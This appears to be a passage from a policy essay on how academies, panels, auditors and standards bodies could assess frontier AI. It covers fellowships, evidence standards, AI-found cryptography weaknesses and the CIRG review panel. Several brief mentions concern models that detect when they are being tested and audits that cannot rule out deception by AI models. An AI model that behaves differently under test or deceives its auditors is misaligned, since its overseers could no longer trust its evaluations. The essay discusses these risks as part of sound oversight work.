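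Outside groups now supply some of the missing expertise. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains people who already work there and helps run a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics say such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry.

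Kosar thinks the programmes do more good than harm, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on the private sector for people it could hire itself. The critics also have a point, because a fellow may help to draft a bill in private, while a witness at a hearing speaks in public and names an employer. Still, an office that gave up its fellow might have only a company's briefing to work from. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

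Congress could publish who pays each fellow and bar fellows from working on bills that would directly affect their funders. These rules would cost little, but they would not increase the number of experts.

### Can a panel keep up?

Developers can change a model several times during a normal Academies study. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that audit results can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust their models and the surrounding software, and users change what they do. They propose that every conclusion list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

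An academy could limit its findings to a specific version of a model and its safeguards without any new powers. A panel might report that a named version gave a novice little help with a dangerous experiment while its safeguards were on. The finding would expire if the developer changed the model or the safeguards. Kalkar and colleagues would also tie findings to a particular use, since a model that drafts emails safely may still assess job applicants poorly.

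Advisory bodies also partly choose how long their studies take. Germany kept its parliamentary technology office, which had a study of generative AI ready six months after ChatGPT appeared. Many questions change more slowly than the models. A panel could spend a year studying whether the law should protect employees who report dangers, or how to tell that a model has detected a test, and still be useful.

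A harder problem is that AI may start producing results faster than people can check them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* reports that Claude took about a week to develop the attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Volunteers who meet every few weeks could not keep up with a steady supply of such results.

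### How much evidence should a government wait for?

Faster studies would not settle how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" measures. They wanted researchers to list the ways AI could cause harm and measure its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also wanted researchers to list possible policies and work out which would suit different conditions.

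This caution is sensible because a government that acts on a mistaken forecast may burden useful products without making anyone safer. Agreeing in advance on which evidence should trigger which response could also help people who disagree about whether that evidence will ever appear.

Casper and colleagues replied that these goals are easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had met them. They also argued that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount warnings.

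Their most serious objection is that companies can misuse calls for evidence to delay action. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more proof while casting doubt on the proof that existed. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". This history does not show that everyone who calls for evidence wants delay.

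Casper and colleagues separate rules on what a developer may do from rules on the process it must follow. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to make developers register their models, report incidents and document their safety tests, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute. California and Illinois have since passed laws that cover several more.

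Casper and colleagues concede that paperwork is a burden and that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They argue that the burden is light because leading developers already do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers. This is a good answer for the largest companies, although Casper and colleagues estimate the burden without measuring it.

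They also found that the 2024 article did not disclose company ties held by five of its 17 authors. One was vice-president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded firms. Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead California's expert group, was among the five. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them. Readers should have had this information because the article argued about regulation that could affect these companies, but the omission does not refute its argument.

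The two sides have since moved closer. In a fuller statement of their case in July 2025, Bommasani and his co-authors listed their company ties, warned that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and recommended more testing before release, more disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model. A panel can describe the evidence, but the standard of proof is partly a value judgement, as it was for the maize. If a sponsor asks whether there is "enough evidence to regulate", the panel should ask which regulation the sponsor means, because an incident-reporting rule needs much less evidence than a ban on releasing a model.

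### Two sets of cryptography findings

In late 2026, two announcements about encryption showed that an outside panel can do far more when it sees the evidence.

The first concerned lattices, grids of points in many dimensions. New US encryption standards rely on lattice problems that should be too hard even for quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. On November 16 Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers results found by an unreleased Claude model. Rumours of a devastating discovery spread before Anthropic published four papers with machine-checked proofs on November 30. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its assessment the same day.

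One paper described a quantum method that would beat earlier attacks on very large versions of some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that at the sizes people use, the method would need vastly more computing than the best known attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. CIRG's panel expected somebody to improve the method soon, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards because today's systems would be easier for a quantum computer to break.

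The panel was still needed even though the proofs were machine-checked. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) points out that a verified proof does not necessarily establish the security consequences people attribute to it. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to work out whether an attacker has the resources to use it and what a bank should do. The panel did this within two weeks of seeing the results.

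It is less clear who set up the panel. Press accounts describe the cryptographers as forming it themselves, and name no outside convener or funder. The members serve in a personal capacity. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the Anthropic engineer whose post drew attention to the panel's website on November 29 said it was "not an Anthropic group". Several members had received Anthropic's results 13 days before that post, which may have prompted them to organise, but the timing does not prove it. According to Free Press Journal's *Not An Anthropic Group*, the website also left open how the panel would choose cases and whether it had formal authority. The panel could answer most of these questions with a short statement about its origin, funding and rules.

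Some members also have ties to companies whose products depend on cryptography. Justin Thaler is a research partner at the investment firm a16z, and Chris Peikert is chief scientific officer at Algorand, a blockchain project. These ties are a small worry in this case because any cryptographer can check the panel's assessment against the published papers.

Communication with the public went less well. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received an early copy, told people before publication that the result did not appear to affect major cryptocurrencies. The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026) reports that he afterwards asked why Anthropic had left such reassurance to "random folks like me". A standing panel with an agreed procedure could have published a short holding statement as soon as the rumours began.

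The second announcement came on December 5, in a joint statement by Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards, but they did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods.

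There is a good reason for this secrecy, because the details could help attackers before organisations can replace vulnerable systems. But outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, and the first official warnings did little to help them. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) called for encryption upgrades to speed up immediately, but the same day the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger.

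The public can still draw some conclusions from what the companies do. Both have moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is expensive, so it is better evidence than the statement alone that they take the weaknesses seriously. It is weaker evidence that there is no immediate threat, because a company that had found something worse would also hurry and would have good reason to keep people calm.

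Briefed officials can examine the findings, but the US government has its own interests. It wants to protect American networks, and its intelligence agencies still want to read foreign messages, as they did during the 1996 encryption study. As that study suggests, Congress could ask for a small panel of cleared cryptographers, with members from outside both the companies and the agencies, to examine the withheld findings. The panel could then report publicly whether the official advice fits the evidence, without describing the weaknesses.

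No such review had been announced by December 5. On November 30, before the lattice papers appeared, two House Democrats asked a Republican committee chairman to arrange a classified briefing with the companies and government agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. A briefing would inform lawmakers, but few of them could check whether what they heard was accurate.

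Peikert has proposed that AI companies give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and report the attacks that failed. This would help even when nothing is secret. If a company publishes only successes, outsiders can't tell whether its models have failed a thousand times to break a widely used system or were never tested on it.

### What would each remedy fix?

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to deal with these obstacles. Each reduces one obstacle, but most make another worse.

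| Remedy | What it would improve | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right to see company tests | Access to evidence | Needs new law, secure facilities and someone to settle disputes |
| Independent auditors | Checks on confidential evidence | Auditors may want to please whoever pays them |
| Cooling-off periods | Independence from former employers | Fewer experts to choose from |
| Rapid standing panels | Speed | Takes up experts' time and leaves less room for public comment |
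| Technical staff in legislatures | Less reliance on lobbyists and fellows | Perhaps $100 million a year in the US, and a later Congress could close the office |
| Industry-funded standards body | Money, skilled staff and early access | Developers may influence the standards |

A right of access would make the most difference, because even an independent panel cannot assess a test it has not seen. Deciding which requests are reasonable is difficult. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write down their questions and the evidence they need before they start. A company that objects would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If important evidence still did not arrive, the evaluators could report that they had too little to reach a finding, so a company could not pass by withholding it. An academy panel could adopt that last rule now by listing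 in its report what it requested and what each developer refused.

Auditors could see material that a company would never put in a public access file. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly audits for catastrophic risk by auditors who are financially independent of them. A California law passed in September 2026 officially recognizes qualified evaluators but does not require developers to use one. Federal proposals for regular outside assessments had not become law by early December.

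Even after an audit, outsiders may have to take much of what a company says on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors would see more confidential material and rely less on the company's statements. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception, and Brundage and colleagues say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Their admission about the limits of current audits is more believable because several of them work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if audits were required.

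Auditors also need some protection from the companies they examine. Kalkar and colleagues would have developers pay evaluators through a fund. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, so developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body that can withdraw accreditation. They also call for cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry in either direction. These would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but the pool of qualified evaluators is already small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. A government could begin by barring people only from work on their recent employer's models and extend the rule as more evaluators qualify.

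More public money would enlarge the pool. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a new congressional technology office would cost about $100 million a year. FAS instead proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a national AI laboratory, which could avoid federal pay limits. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while a comparable existing laboratory has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to establish, so a new one would not help with decisions due in the next few months. The department sponsoring the laboratory would also be responsible for promoting AI exports.

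The industry-funded standards body is the most ambitious of these proposals and the hardest to judge. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and a government agency supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. On July 17, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

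The plan could address access, speed and pay together, and a company leader was willing to propose it. But if developers fund the body, they may also gain influence over what counts as safe. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms whose products they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this influence by having more public members than industry members on its board, but public members can also develop conflicts of interest.

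Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work instead. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, while developers would fund shared testing tools and public-interest organisations would run the tests. Developers would commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This is a better design than a single industry-funded body, because a developer that disliked a result could not easily cut off the people who produced it. But it depends on donors or governments to pay for the standards, and the proposal gives no estimate of the cost. An academy could reasonably help to write the standards if no developer paid for its work.

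### Which tasks suit an academy now?

An academy is well placed to review published research on AI's effects on jobs, schools or security, and to explain where experts disagree. It can assess results that a developer has published in full, as CIRG did with the lattice papers. It can also advise on how to test models, what auditors should report and when an old finding should lapse. These tasks need expertise and independence more than legal power, and most of the advice would still apply after a particular model is replaced.

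A cleared panel could take on a few secret questions, such as the withheld cryptography findings, if a government or legislature ordered the agencies to cooperate and the companies agreed to. The 1996 study took years from the order to the report, so this panel would need a deadline measured in weeks and members who already had clearances.

Academies are badly suited to deciding whether a developer may release a particular model, checking its security or monitoring its behavior after release. Those jobs require continuous access, staff who can run tests at short notice and the power to act on a bad result. Legislators can provide these to testing institutes, auditors and regulators. An academy panel could review these bodies' methods every year or two, which would give governments an outside opinion on the testers as well as the companies.

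If a government asks an academy whether an unreleased model is safe, the academy should agree on access with the developer before it signs the contract. The developer would have to list its relevant tests, share the results, and give the academy enough time with the model to repeat the most important tests. If the developer refuses, the academy should turn the study down, as the US Academies' rules require when the evidence is not sufficient to answer the question.
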